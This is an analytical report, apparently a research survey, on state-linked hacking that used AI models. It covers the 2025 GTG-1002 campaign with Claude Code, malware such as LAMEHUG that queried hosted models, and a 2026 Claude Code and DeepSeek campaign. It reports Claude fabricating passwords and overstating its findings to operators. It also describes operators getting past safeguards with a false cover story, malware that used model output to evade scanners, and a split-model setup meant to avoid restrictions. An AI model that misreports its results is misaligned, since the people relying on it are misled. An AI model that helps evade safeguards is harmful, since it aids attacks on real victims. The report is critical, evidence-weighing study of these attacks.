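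These shares are mostly lower than 10 to 20 percent, but the figures may not conflict, because Anthropic does not define "effort". It could mean time, the number of tasks, or how difficult or important the work was. An operator who decides in five minutes whether to break into a government agency has made one of the most important decisions in very little of the total time.

Anthropic's other statements do not settle the matter, because they apply the 80 to 90 percent figure to different things. The Anthropic announcement describes it as a share of "the campaign". Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security describes it as a share of tasks, with people reviewing Claude's output and directing it in the remaining 10 to 20 percent. In his spoken testimony, Graham described it as a share of the work that had previously required humans. That last version involves a comparison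 with how a human team would have done the job, which Anthropic has not published.

Counting tasks gives a human share close to Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20%. Its example of a break-in lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, a human share of 12.5%. The database example lists nine actions by Claude and two by the operator, or about 18%. Anthropic may have used "effort" to mean something like a count of tasks, but this is an inference from only two examples. The result also depends on how finely Anthropic divided up the work. If it had described Claude's 14 actions in the break-in as seven larger ones, the human share would have been 22%.

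None of these measures appears to include building the framework. Anthropic's description of the human role covers starting the attacks and making decisions during them, but not the programming beforehand. That programming might have been most of the total human work if the group had attacked a single organisation, but it would be a smaller share across about 30 targets. Anthropic does not estimate how long the programming took or how many people worked on it.

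Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number. The ten-person figure fits the upper end of Anthropic's estimate of automation, because the total work would be ten times the operator's share if the operator did 10 percent of it, but only five times at 20 percent. Neither Graham nor Klein explained how the company arrived at the figure, and Klein added that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

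Anthropic based its conclusions about automation on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Nobody could have typed several requests a second. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files and not writing explanations for a person to read.

The speed of the requests is good evidence that they came from software, but weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions, because an ordinary program can send prepared requests just as quickly. The accounts of Claude choosing which systems to explore and which credentials to try are better evidence that it was deciding, but readers have only Anthropic's summaries of these choices. For this and other reasons, outside experts disputed how much the report had established.

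### Invented passwords and exaggerated results

Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information to its operators as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not.

Anthropic gives no error rate, and its descriptions of the problem vary. The full report says Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The shorter announcement mentions only occasional false credentials and exaggerated claims that information was secret. Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning they made up incorrect information. These statements are roughly compatible, but they don't show what share of the results the operators threw away.

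Some of these errors would have been easy to catch. Trying a stolen password shows whether it works, and the framework already had tools for checking whether a flaw was real. A claim that a document is valuable or secret is harder to check, because someone has to read the document and know what is already public. Automatic checks would therefore have helped most during the break-in and least with the stolen data, where Claude worked most independently.

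The framework's record-keeping could also have spread mistakes. If Claude recorded a false success, later sessions might have planned around access the group did not have. Anthropic does not say whether this happened. It reports only cases where Claude claimed too much, but Claude may also have overlooked useful systems or documents. An operator who read only Claude's summaries would have been unlikely to notice.

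Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, yet its examples describe only two to twenty minutes of review for hours of work. That might be enough time to read a summary and test a few passwords, but not to check the contents of a large database. The examples may leave out some of the checking, or they may describe runs that went well. Either way, humans would typically have done a larger share of the work than the review times suggest.

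Anthropic concluded that false results remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham listed the need for human approval as a separate limitation, but the campaign doesn't show that Claude was unable to continue without it. The operators designed the framework and had reasons to keep the main decisions for themselves even if Claude had been perfectly reliable. An intelligence service may want a person to decide whether to enter a foreign government's network, since discovery could have political consequences. In later operations covered by Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI did even more of the hands-on work, but Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed what to take.

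## How well the account of the September 2025 campaign holds up

Security researchers began to dispute Anthropic's account within a day of its release. Of its four main claims, the best supported is that hackers used Claude accounts to attack about 30 organisations. The claim that the hackers worked for the Chinese state is plausible, but most of the evidence is unpublished. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it could see only part of that work. The claim that this was the first such attack depends on that estimate.

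### One source and its interests

Most accounts of the campaign trace back to Anthropic. US senators Hassan and Ernst relied on its report when they wrote to the National Cyber Director. *FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in harmless-looking fragments, lists the campaign as "directly observed", also with Anthropic as the source. That entry includes the 80 to 90 percent figure, which belongs in the list's lower grade for things a company inferred.

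Some retellings also changed where the targets were. Lee wrote of about 30 US targets in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified to Congress alongside Anthropic's Logan Graham, also placed the targets across the United States. Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security described them as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may be American.

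All 26 techniques in MITRE's catalogue entry rest on a single reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation. It adds no victims, exact dates or server addresses, but it maps the campaign to standard techniques, which defenders can compare with the attacks their own alarms cover. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, since "likely China nexus" does not commit it to state sponsorship.

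MITRE's entry on the campaign includes two details that Anthropic did not publish. MITRE classifies the operators' penetration-testing machines as compromised servers, although Anthropic wrote only that the machines were dedicated to that work. MITRE also describes data leaving "over Claude", but Anthropic did not specify the route. These details may be MITRE's interpretation or errors, but the entry contains no separate evidence for them.

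Anthropic had reasons to want attention for the story. It sells AI to security teams, and in its report it urged them to use AI for defence and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. He told Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

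The Stack also recalled an earlier exaggeration by Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, who wrote in 2024 that one of the company's models could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

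Much of the 2025 account is unflattering to Anthropic. The operators used a false story to get past its safeguards, and its model produced false information. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks and suggested that any request to look for weaknesses should be flagged immediately.

LeCun's charge also fits poorly with the three steps that Graham told Congress to take immediately: government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and better tools for defenders. None of these restricts open-weight models, and LeCun's employer, which publishes the Llama models, had its own stake in the dispute. But Graham also used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, and Magaziner cited it in opposing a planned sale of Nvidia chips. Anthropic therefore had a policy interest in blaming China and a commercial interest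 in presenting AI as essential to defence. These interests justify asking for evidence, but they do not show that the account is false.

### The misuse of Claude accounts

Anthropic could observe the misuse directly because the requests and outputs passed through its servers. A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), noted that the company had not explained how it learned of the attack. A month later, Graham testified under oath that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems had triggered a staff investigation.

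Critics objected most to the lack of indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop. A specialist who writes under the name djnn listed what reports of this kind normally include, such as domain names, fingerprints of malicious files and the tools the attackers used. Anthropic described types of tools but did not name any. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that the lack of detail leaves readers to guess at parts of what happened.

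Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing is reasonable for these partners, who could search for the group on their own services, but everyone else has to take Anthropic's word for both the campaign and the sharing. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

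Beaumont also thought existing detection systems would catch most of the open-source tools. If he was right, the missing indicators hurt defenders less than readers who wanted to check the account. Server addresses could still have helped an organisation find out whether the group had already broken in.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one by the security firm Volexity, which in October 2025 published indicators for a group it linked to China. Volexity could examine the attacks but, unlike Anthropic, had to infer the group's use of language models from the pace and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI's records later matched activity that Volexity had described. Anthropic published nothing that would let a victim or a security firm make a similar match for GTG-1002.

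The evidence for the break-ins is also weaker than the evidence for the attempts, because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Anthropic writes that it "validated" a handful of intrusions but does not explain how. The organisations it notified could have checked their own logs.

Later cases make this kind of misuse easier to believe. Servers left exposed during a 2026 campaign that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek gave outsiders evidence that did not come from Anthropic. That evidence supports the general claim that attackers can use Claude Code this way, but it is not about GTG-1002.

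Anthropic's September 2026 report adds more cases, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. These cases again rely on the company's own records, though Anthropic now publishes more of those records. The 2026 report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to the broadcaster WDBO.

### The link to the Chinese state

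Anthropic stated its high confidence in November 2025 without giving reasons. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but criticised "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star. His reply is weak evidence because China routinely rejects such accusations and would probably have responded much the same way whether or not this one was true.

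Klein and Graham later cited the network the operators used, their targets and their working hours as some of the reasons for the attribution. Klein added that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic could see when the operators worked and how they connected to Claude, but not who paid them. Intelligence agencies, or security firms that track the same network, would be better placed to judge who was behind the campaign.

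The working hours are weaker evidence than they may seem. Anthropic had less than a month of confirmed activity, which would have included only three or four weekends. Klein mentioned one apparent Chinese holiday, while Graham's written testimony refers to "holidays."

The attack methods could add little to the attribution, because most of the tools were free and widely used. Balassone and colleagues also warn that shared AI agents may make the traces left by different attackers more alike. The attribution therefore depends heavily on the overlap between the operators' network and those of earlier Chinese groups, and Anthropic has not published the evidence for that overlap.

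Some critics found it odd that Chinese government hackers would use an American model. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the hackers' place she would have built something in-house. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message.

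Graham said the group chose Claude because it was among the best models for coding and working as an agent. Chinese groups had used ChatGPT and Gemini before, so the choice was not unusual. Saade's theory is harder to reconcile with Graham's testimony that the group spread its work over many accounts and hid its location. A group that wanted publicity might still have taken such precautions to make the operation look real, but nothing Anthropic has published supports this.

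The exposed servers from 2026 do not strengthen the attribution, because evidence that another group used Claude Code does not show who employed the operators of GTG-1002.

### The 80 to 90 percent figure

Only the operators could have known how the whole job was divided between people and software. Anthropic said it could see only the use of Claude, so it would have missed an operator checking passwords by hand, running a tool separately or using another company's model. For example, if Anthropic saw signs of 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, another 30 hours of human work it couldn't see would cut Claude's share from 90% to 69%.

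Anthropic makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. It writes that the pace, volume and pattern of the requests "confirms" the 80 to 90 percent figure, and that the pace "proves" the use of an autonomous model. But its announcement first gave the pace as thousands of requests per second, more than a hundred times too high, and Anthropic later corrected this to several per second. The full report gives the lower rate.

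The corrected rate still fits a largely automated campaign, but it is less remarkable. Claude Code sends a new request each time a tool returns a result, without anyone typing. If each session sent one every five seconds, 15 sessions would produce three requests a second. A group attacking several targets at once could easily have run that many. The rate also does not show how often a person stepped in. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes. Anthropic does not say how long the peak lasted.

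It is also unclear whether work done by ordinary software should count as Claude's. Anthropic's example of a break-in lists scanning among Claude's actions, although a conventional scanner presumably did much of the scanning once Claude had started it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. She also wanted to know how often people intervened and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions per attack is only a partial answer.

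Many researchers compared the use of AI to Metasploit, a collection of attack tools that hackers have used for decades, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). They considered such tools useful but didn't think they made hackers much more capable. Anthropic agrees that the techniques were old but argues that linking them together was new. Its later study of 832 banned accounts concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, although Anthropic assigned those risk levels itself.

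The Metasploit comparison is also incomplete, because a person using Metasploit usually chooses an attack and interprets the result, whereas Anthropic describes Claude doing both across many systems. Outsiders would need the logs to judge how well Claude did either.

Anthropic's 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did, not its success rate, so Claude could have got much of that work wrong. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, treated the figure as a success rate when he asked Ars Technica why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, while other users had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. He refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than anyone else.

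Others were also getting strong results with automated hacking, which makes a highly automated campaign credible but cannot confirm what percentage of this one was automated. CyberScoop pointed out that a tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site that rewards people for finding flaws, and that researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Coates told Congress about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of the flaws it reported were valid.

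Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded. Four break-ins out of 30 targets would be a success rate of about 13%. A spy agency might accept that rate if each failure took an operator only a few minutes. Some attacks may also have been unfinished when Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic has not compared these results with those of a human team attacking similar targets, so it is unclear whether automation raised or lowered the success rate. The low rate affects how much the campaign matters, but it does not contradict the claim that Claude did most of the work.

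James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accepted that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, but stressed that people still controlled key elements. The exposed servers of 2026 make that broad conclusion more plausible, but they do not strengthen the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, because how one group divided its work cannot be inferred from another group's files.

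### The claim to be first

Anthropic said only that it believed this was the first "documented" attack on such a scale with so little human involvement. Anyone can search earlier public reports for such an attack, but there is no way to check whether one went unreported. Anthropic cannot see what other providers' customers do or how people use open-weight models on their own machines, and spy agencies rarely announce their methods.

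Even the narrower claim to a first depends on how much human involvement is allowed. The extortionist whom Anthropic described in August had also used Claude Code inside victims' networks. Anthropic distinguishes the September campaign from that case by how much people intervened, so the claim has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's estimate of the share of the work done by people.

The full report also claims that an AI agent had for the first time gained access to confirmed high-value targets "for intelligence collection". The stated purpose matters because the extortionist's victims had also included government bodies.

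Others often dropped Anthropic's caution when they repeated its claim that GTG-1002 came first. Hassan and Ernst attributed the claim to Anthropic but left out its words "what we believe is". Magaziner went further at the hearing, calling the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack by China's government against the United States. Later cases cannot confirm that GTG-1002 came first, but records of an earlier attack could still disprove it.

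## State groups that built models into malware and infrastructure

The operators of the September 2025 campaign started and supervised Claude's work themselves. Malware can also send requests to a model on its own while it runs on an infected machine. A group can similarly connect a model to the tools that manage its own servers. Google and Microsoft have reported both uses by state-linked groups, but they mostly saw such groups using models for advice or for code that people ran later.

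### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). An attached archive contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. Some versions were disguised as a document, and another as an AI image generator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the attackers targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector.

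Google had seen the same malware used against Ukraine in June and calls it PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the November edition of a series on attackers' use of AI, explains how it worked. Once a victim opened the program, it sent fixed requests in plain English to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned Windows commands to collect details about the computer and its network and to copy documents from the victim's folders. The malware ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

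The model's role in LAMEHUG was between writing code and acting as an agent. The malware ran the model's commands on the victim's machine immediately, without human review. But it sent the results to the attackers rather than back to the model, so the model could not choose the next step as an agent would.

The commands were simple enough that the attackers could have written them into the program. They may have had the model generate them instead to make the malware harder to recognise, since a scanner that looks for known malicious commands would not find them in the file. The requests also went to a service that many programmers use. MITRE ATT&CK classifies this exchange as two-way communication through a legitimate web service, a method attackers normally use to pass their own orders to malware. However, the malware depended on an outside service and on the model returning commands that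 worked.

That service was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Qwen2.5-Coder is an open-weight model, so the attackers could have run it on their own server, but they used Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access tokens. The security company Cato Networks counted about 270 tokens, in an analysis listed by the AI Incident Database. If the tokens were stolen, Hugging Face's records would have pointed first to their rightful owners. With so many tokens, the malware would also have kept working if Hugging Face had cancelled a few.

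CERT-UA linked the activity to the Russian group APT28 with a "moderate level of confidence", in an alert quoted by Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Google also attributed the malware to APT28 but gave no level of confidence. APT28, also called Forest Blizzard, is one of the five groups whose accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024.

Google called this the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations, but did not report how many machines the malware infected or what the attackers learned from the documents. The state-linked group thought the design worth using and kept developing it, but there is no evidence that it worked better than ordinary malware. Later versions were better disguised and communicated with the attackers' servers in a different way.

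### Malware that called Gemini

HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, used a similar design with a hosted model. It requested source code from Gemini and compiled it in the computer's memory. The resulting program then downloaded and started another piece of malware. In the February 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the design was probably meant to defeat scans of the malware file and monitoring of network traffic.

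Google did not tie HONESTCUE to any state or known group. It suspected that the developer was one person or a small team with modest skills, still testing the idea. The many samples differed only slightly, and the same user submitted them all to an online virus-scanning service, possibly to check whether antivirus products would catch them. APT28, by contrast, had sent LAMEHUG to real targets.

HONESTCUE sent its requests to Google's own servers, but they were hard to recognise because they were for ordinary programming work. Google thought it unlikely that anyone who didn't know about the malware would consider them malicious. A misuse classifier that judged each request separately would have had little to flag.

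Google's reports describe two other programs that called Gemini. PROMPTFLUX, from June 2025, was designed to have the model rewrite the malware's code to evade antivirus software. The developer had switched off part of this feature, and the program could not yet break into anything. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a more advanced program that attacks Android phones. The malware sent Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returned instructions on where to tap or swipe. This cycle could repeat until the malware reached its goal, which made PROMPTSPY much closer to an agent than LAMEHUG.

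Google did not attribute either program to a state. It linked only LAMEHUG to a government among the malware in its reports up to May 2026 that called a model while running.

Russian-linked attackers also used models to write malware in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that they had attacked Ukrainian organisations with two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, padded with harmless code that a model had apparently written. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, only to look like a routine administrative script. CANFAIL contained comments explaining that certain blocks of code were unused. Google calls this malware "AI-enabled", although the attackers used the model only before the attack.

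### Models and the groups' infrastructure

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes how the North Korean group Coral Sleet used agents to manage the servers and other systems from which it ran its operations. The model acted on systems the group already controlled, not in a victim's network. This is a fairly safe place for attackers to try out agents, because the work resembles routine website maintenance and a mistake is less likely to alert a victim.

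Microsoft saw this use as an early experiment. It had not observed attackers using agents at scale, and it thought unreliable results and operational risk were holding them back. People still chose the targets and objectives, according to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*. Greg Schlomer said on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026) that AI suited the North Korean groups because they were "scrappy" and liked to try things quickly and build on whatever worked.

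A few weeks later, Microsoft wrote in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) that a human was still typically involved in attacks that used AI. It also gave one of the few figures for AI's effect, a click-through rate of up to 54% for AI-assisted phishing emails, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, an increase of 350%. The figures cover criminals as well as state groups, and Microsoft did not explain how it identified the AI-assisted emails.

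The Chinese group APT27 also used a model for its infrastructure, but only to write code. Gemini helped it develop software that probably managed a relay network, a chain of devices that forwards traffic to hide an attack's origin. The software supported routers and mobile internet devices, which would make the group's traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Google reported that Gemini sped up development, but did not report that the finished software used a model.

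Google suspects that another Chinese group, UNC6508, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims would then have paid for the computing power, and no model provider could have monitored the requests. UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and kept its access to some networks for more than a year, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026).

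It is unclear what UNC6508 used the model for. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as writing that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which suggests it was still learning. The group might have used the model to sort stolen research or write code, or might not yet have got any useful results from it.

### From "no breakthrough" to routine use

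Google's tracker became steadily more alarming between November 2025 and September 2026, but its findings were not all about the same thing. In November 2025, Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", mainly because of malware such as LAMEHUG, but in the same edition it judged that most of the state groups it saw using Gemini were becoming more productive without gaining new capabilities.

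In the February 2026 edition, Google wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups, but that none of these groups had achieved a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Both can be true, just as email is essential to most companies but no longer gives any of them a special advantage.

Google also had better evidence by then that groups acted on the answers they received. A Chinese group that Google calls TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information about particular people, including some in Pakistan, and soon afterwards added similar Pakistani targets to its campaign. In a clearer case, an unidentified group asked Gemini for email addresses and then sent phishing emails to all of them.

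By May 2026, Google was describing the use of AI as "industrial-scale". The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of attack code without AI. The flaws were already public, so AI saved the group labour rather than giving it new knowledge.

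Chinese groups were also moving from asking models for advice to having them carry out tasks. In late 2025, APT31 had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific US targets and write plans for testing them. In one case the group mentioned trying out Hexstrike, which connects models to security tools through MCP. Google's May edition described a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike and another agent tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for exposed systems, recorded what they found and tested for weaknesses. Google did not report that the group broke in.

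In its May edition, Google reported no breakthrough in propaganda campaigns or in attempts to defeat the models' own security, but it did not repeat that claim for hacking groups. It also described attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code it believed was developed with AI. The code belonged to criminals rather than a state group, and Google may have stopped them before they used it.

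In September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and added that their operations had benefited. His statement to The Hacker News appeared in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). This was a working assumption rather than a count, and "some capacity" could include minor uses such as translating an email.

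As of its September edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen a fully autonomous series of attack steps used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports the narrower finding that no one had yet been seen using AI to exploit previously unknown flaws in live targets fully autonomously. One Chinese group had tried to design an automated attack framework with Gemini, but Google disabled its accounts before it could succeed.

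The September edition covered activity from the second quarter of the year. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) about ready-made attack frameworks that use agents. In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

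Some of the apparent growth may come from Google looking in more places. Its January 2025 study covered use of the Gemini web app, while the May 2026 edition also drew on investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The tracker does not include a consistent count of accounts or attacks, so readers cannot calculate a growth rate from the change in its language.

### How the four states differ

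State groups have different jobs, which probably affects how they use AI. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* looks at why groups aligned with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran adopt it differently. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes some of the political background: Russia is fighting a long war in Ukraine and tightening control of information at home, North Korea pays for its weapons partly through cyber theft, and China wants to rely less on foreign AI and chips.

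The table gives examples from each country. "Action" means that the model operated tools through an agent.

| Country and group | Model's role | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: APT28 | Wrote commands that malware ran at once | Collected documents and system details |
| Russia: UNC5792 | Analysed Telegram channels inside monitoring bots | Experimental |
| China: APT41 | Wrote and debugged code | Faster development of attack tools |
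| China: UNC795 | Advised, debugged code, helped build a tool for finding flaws | Regular help, but Gemini refused prohibited requests |
| China: suspected group using Hexstrike and Strix | Action against outside targets | Automated search for weaknesses |
| North Korea: UNC2970 | Researched defence companies, jobs and salaries | Material for more convincing fake recruiters |
| North Korea: APT45 | Analysed flaws and checked attack code | Larger collection of working attack code |
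| North Korea: Coral Sleet | Action on the group's own infrastructure | Early use, with agents not yet seen at scale |
| Iran: APT42 | Advised on targets, wrote phishing emails and code | More convincing approaches to victims |
| Iran: MuddyWater | Helped develop custom malware | New tools, but also exposed the group's server |

Chinese groups used AI in the most ways, and they were the only state-linked groups in these reports whose agents Google saw working against outside targets. Some also tried to avoid depending on one provider, so each provider may see only part of their work. UNC5673, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another group that used several models to write attack code and phishing emails and to fix errors.

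North Korean groups used AI heavily for deception and theft. UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, had Gemini write messages in Spanish, including excuses for rescheduling meetings, to approach people whose language it did not speak. It also used faked images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade victims to install malware. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that by September the group was using AI in more stages of its operations.

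Iranian groups also put much of their effort into deceiving people, but more often to gather intelligence. APT42 gave Gemini targets' biographies and asked for a believable reason to contact them. It also tried to build an agent that would answer plain-language questions from databases of personal information, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. A working version would have been as useful for tracking people as for hacking. Google closed the accounts and did not report that the agent worked.

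Using a hosted model can expose an attacker's operation to the provider, as happened to the Iranian group MuddyWater. The group had relied on public tools and was starting to write its own malware. While asking Gemini for help with a script, it pasted in an encryption key and the address of a server it used to control infected machines. Google used the information to disrupt the wider campaign.

Russia is the hardest to compare with the other three countries because the evidence comes from different sources. Most of the evidence about Russia here comes from malware sent to Ukraine, while much of the evidence about the others comes from their accounts with American providers. Russian groups may therefore seem more interested in building models into malware partly because Ukrainian investigators find so much of their malware and American providers see so few of their requests. In January 2025,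 Google could not explain why it saw so few Russian groups using Gemini. One explanation it considered was that they were using other companies' models, and LAMEHUG fits that explanation.

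## The 2026 campaign that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek

In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found a server in Hong Kong whose operators had left a folder open to anyone with a web browser. It held files from a hacking campaign against governments and companies, including records of how the operators used Claude Code with DeepSeek's DeepSeek-v4-pro model. Hunt.io published its findings in July in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). The published evidence does not establish whether the operators worked for a state or used Anthropic's model at all, although some later accounts described them as Chinese state hackers who combined two AI models.

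### What the operators left open

Hunt.io had been looking for servers that control TencShell, malware that the security company Cato Networks had described in May and tentatively linked to China. It searched for machines that answered web requests in the same distinctive way as known TencShell servers and found 13, all in Hong Kong, across four hosting providers. One of them had the open folder, which held 2,431 files in 80 subfolders.

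The evidence tying these machines to the campaign varies in strength. Three shared a cryptographic key and ran the same services, and Hunt.io read the files on two of them. A fourth delivered malware that used the same encryption key as the malware on those three. The report lists eight of the other nine only as suspected TencShell servers, so the campaign may have used fewer than 13 machines.

The folder contained victims' source code, stolen data, attack programs, scan results, copies of login pages and hundreds of files of model output. The operators had written their notes in Simplified Chinese. Some of the tools on the server were public ones that penetration testers also use, but Hunt.io concluded from the stolen material next to them that this was not an authorised test.

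Hunt.io warned the affected organisations and national response teams on 6 July, then waited seven days before publishing. It published indicators of compromise, which make this case easier for outsiders to check than the September 2025 campaign. But it released only a small sample of the model output, so readers have to rely on its description of what the AI did. Hunt.io also had a commercial reason to publicise a striking discovery, because it sells the search service it used to find the servers.

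### Confirmed break-ins and unfinished preparations

The operators scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in 10 countries and used a script to score the results. A host is a single machine or address, and one ministry can have hundreds, so the total is not a count of victims. Hunt.io does not list the countries or say how many hosts had weaknesses. It describes successful attacks on two government systems and two companies.

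In Thailand, the operators gained administrator access to a government system and left themselves a way back in. They took a database containing the names, national ID numbers and positions of government employees, and were still active in the system on 9 June. In the folder, 980 files (about 40%) refer to this system. Hunt.io took that as a sign of a lengthy compromise, but an agent can produce hundreds of files in a short time, so the file count is weak evidence of how long the operators had been inside.

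The Afghan target was an application that citizens use to send complaints to the government. The operators stole its source code, encryption keys and database passwords, then wrote an attack program tailored to it. The passwords gave access to the complaints. A foreign intelligence service could use them to spot unrest or identify the people and institutions named in them, but Hunt.io reports no evidence that the operators did so.

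The campaign had two confirmed victims in Taiwan. The operators took source code and database information from a chemical manufacturer, and broke into cloud accounts belonging to a multinational maker of telecoms equipment. They also gathered information about the systems of eight other Taiwanese companies, including three container shipping operators and three makers of drones or other uncrewed vehicles. They tried to guess passwords at one of the eight, but Hunt.io saw no successful attack on any of them.

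The operators had less success with their financial targets, which included billing platforms in Europe, Australia and Asia. They extracted details of administrator accounts from a large payment processor, but their attempts to guess passwords failed. Hunt.io does not say that the account details gave them further access to the processor's systems.

In the United States, the campaign had not moved beyond preparation. The scan logs list two NASA hosts, but there is no sign that the operators pursued them. The operators had also copied web pages belonging to the D.C. Council and to Delaware County, Pennsylvania, apparently for phishing. Their copy of the Council's login page was complete, but their copy of its homepage had no images, and their copy of the county's contact form was unfinished. Hunt.io found no code in the pages for capturing passwords, though the operators could have planned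 to capture them on the server. It does not report that anyone received a link to the pages.

It is unclear how much of the campaign the operators left to AI. The Claude Code records cover only 8 to 12 June, but the three closely linked servers had shared a key since 17 May. According to Hunt.io, the AI helped find ways past defences, reworked attack programs after they failed and built phishing pages. The company does not estimate how much of the work people did in any of the break-ins. It regarded test entries in the Thai database as a sign of hands-on access. A person may well have typed them, but an agent checking whether it could change the data might have left the same entries.

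### Two readings of the AI setup

Hunt.io describes a "split-model" design. Claude Code ran commands, kept sessions alive and handled several tasks in parallel. DeepSeek-v4-pro worked out the attack logic, wrote scripts and made decisions. A file of standing instructions also directed Claude Code to build, test and improve copies of web pages for several targets.

This could mean that two models shared the work, with DeepSeek's model doing the planning and a Claude model operating the tools. The security company Deepwatch understood it this way, writing that the operators used DeepSeek for reasoning that Claude's safeguards would have restricted, and used Claude to act on the results.

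But Claude Code runs commands and saves sessions whichever model it is connected to. The operators may have connected it only to DeepSeek's model, in which case no Claude model was involved. The "split" would then be the normal division of work between a model and its scaffold.

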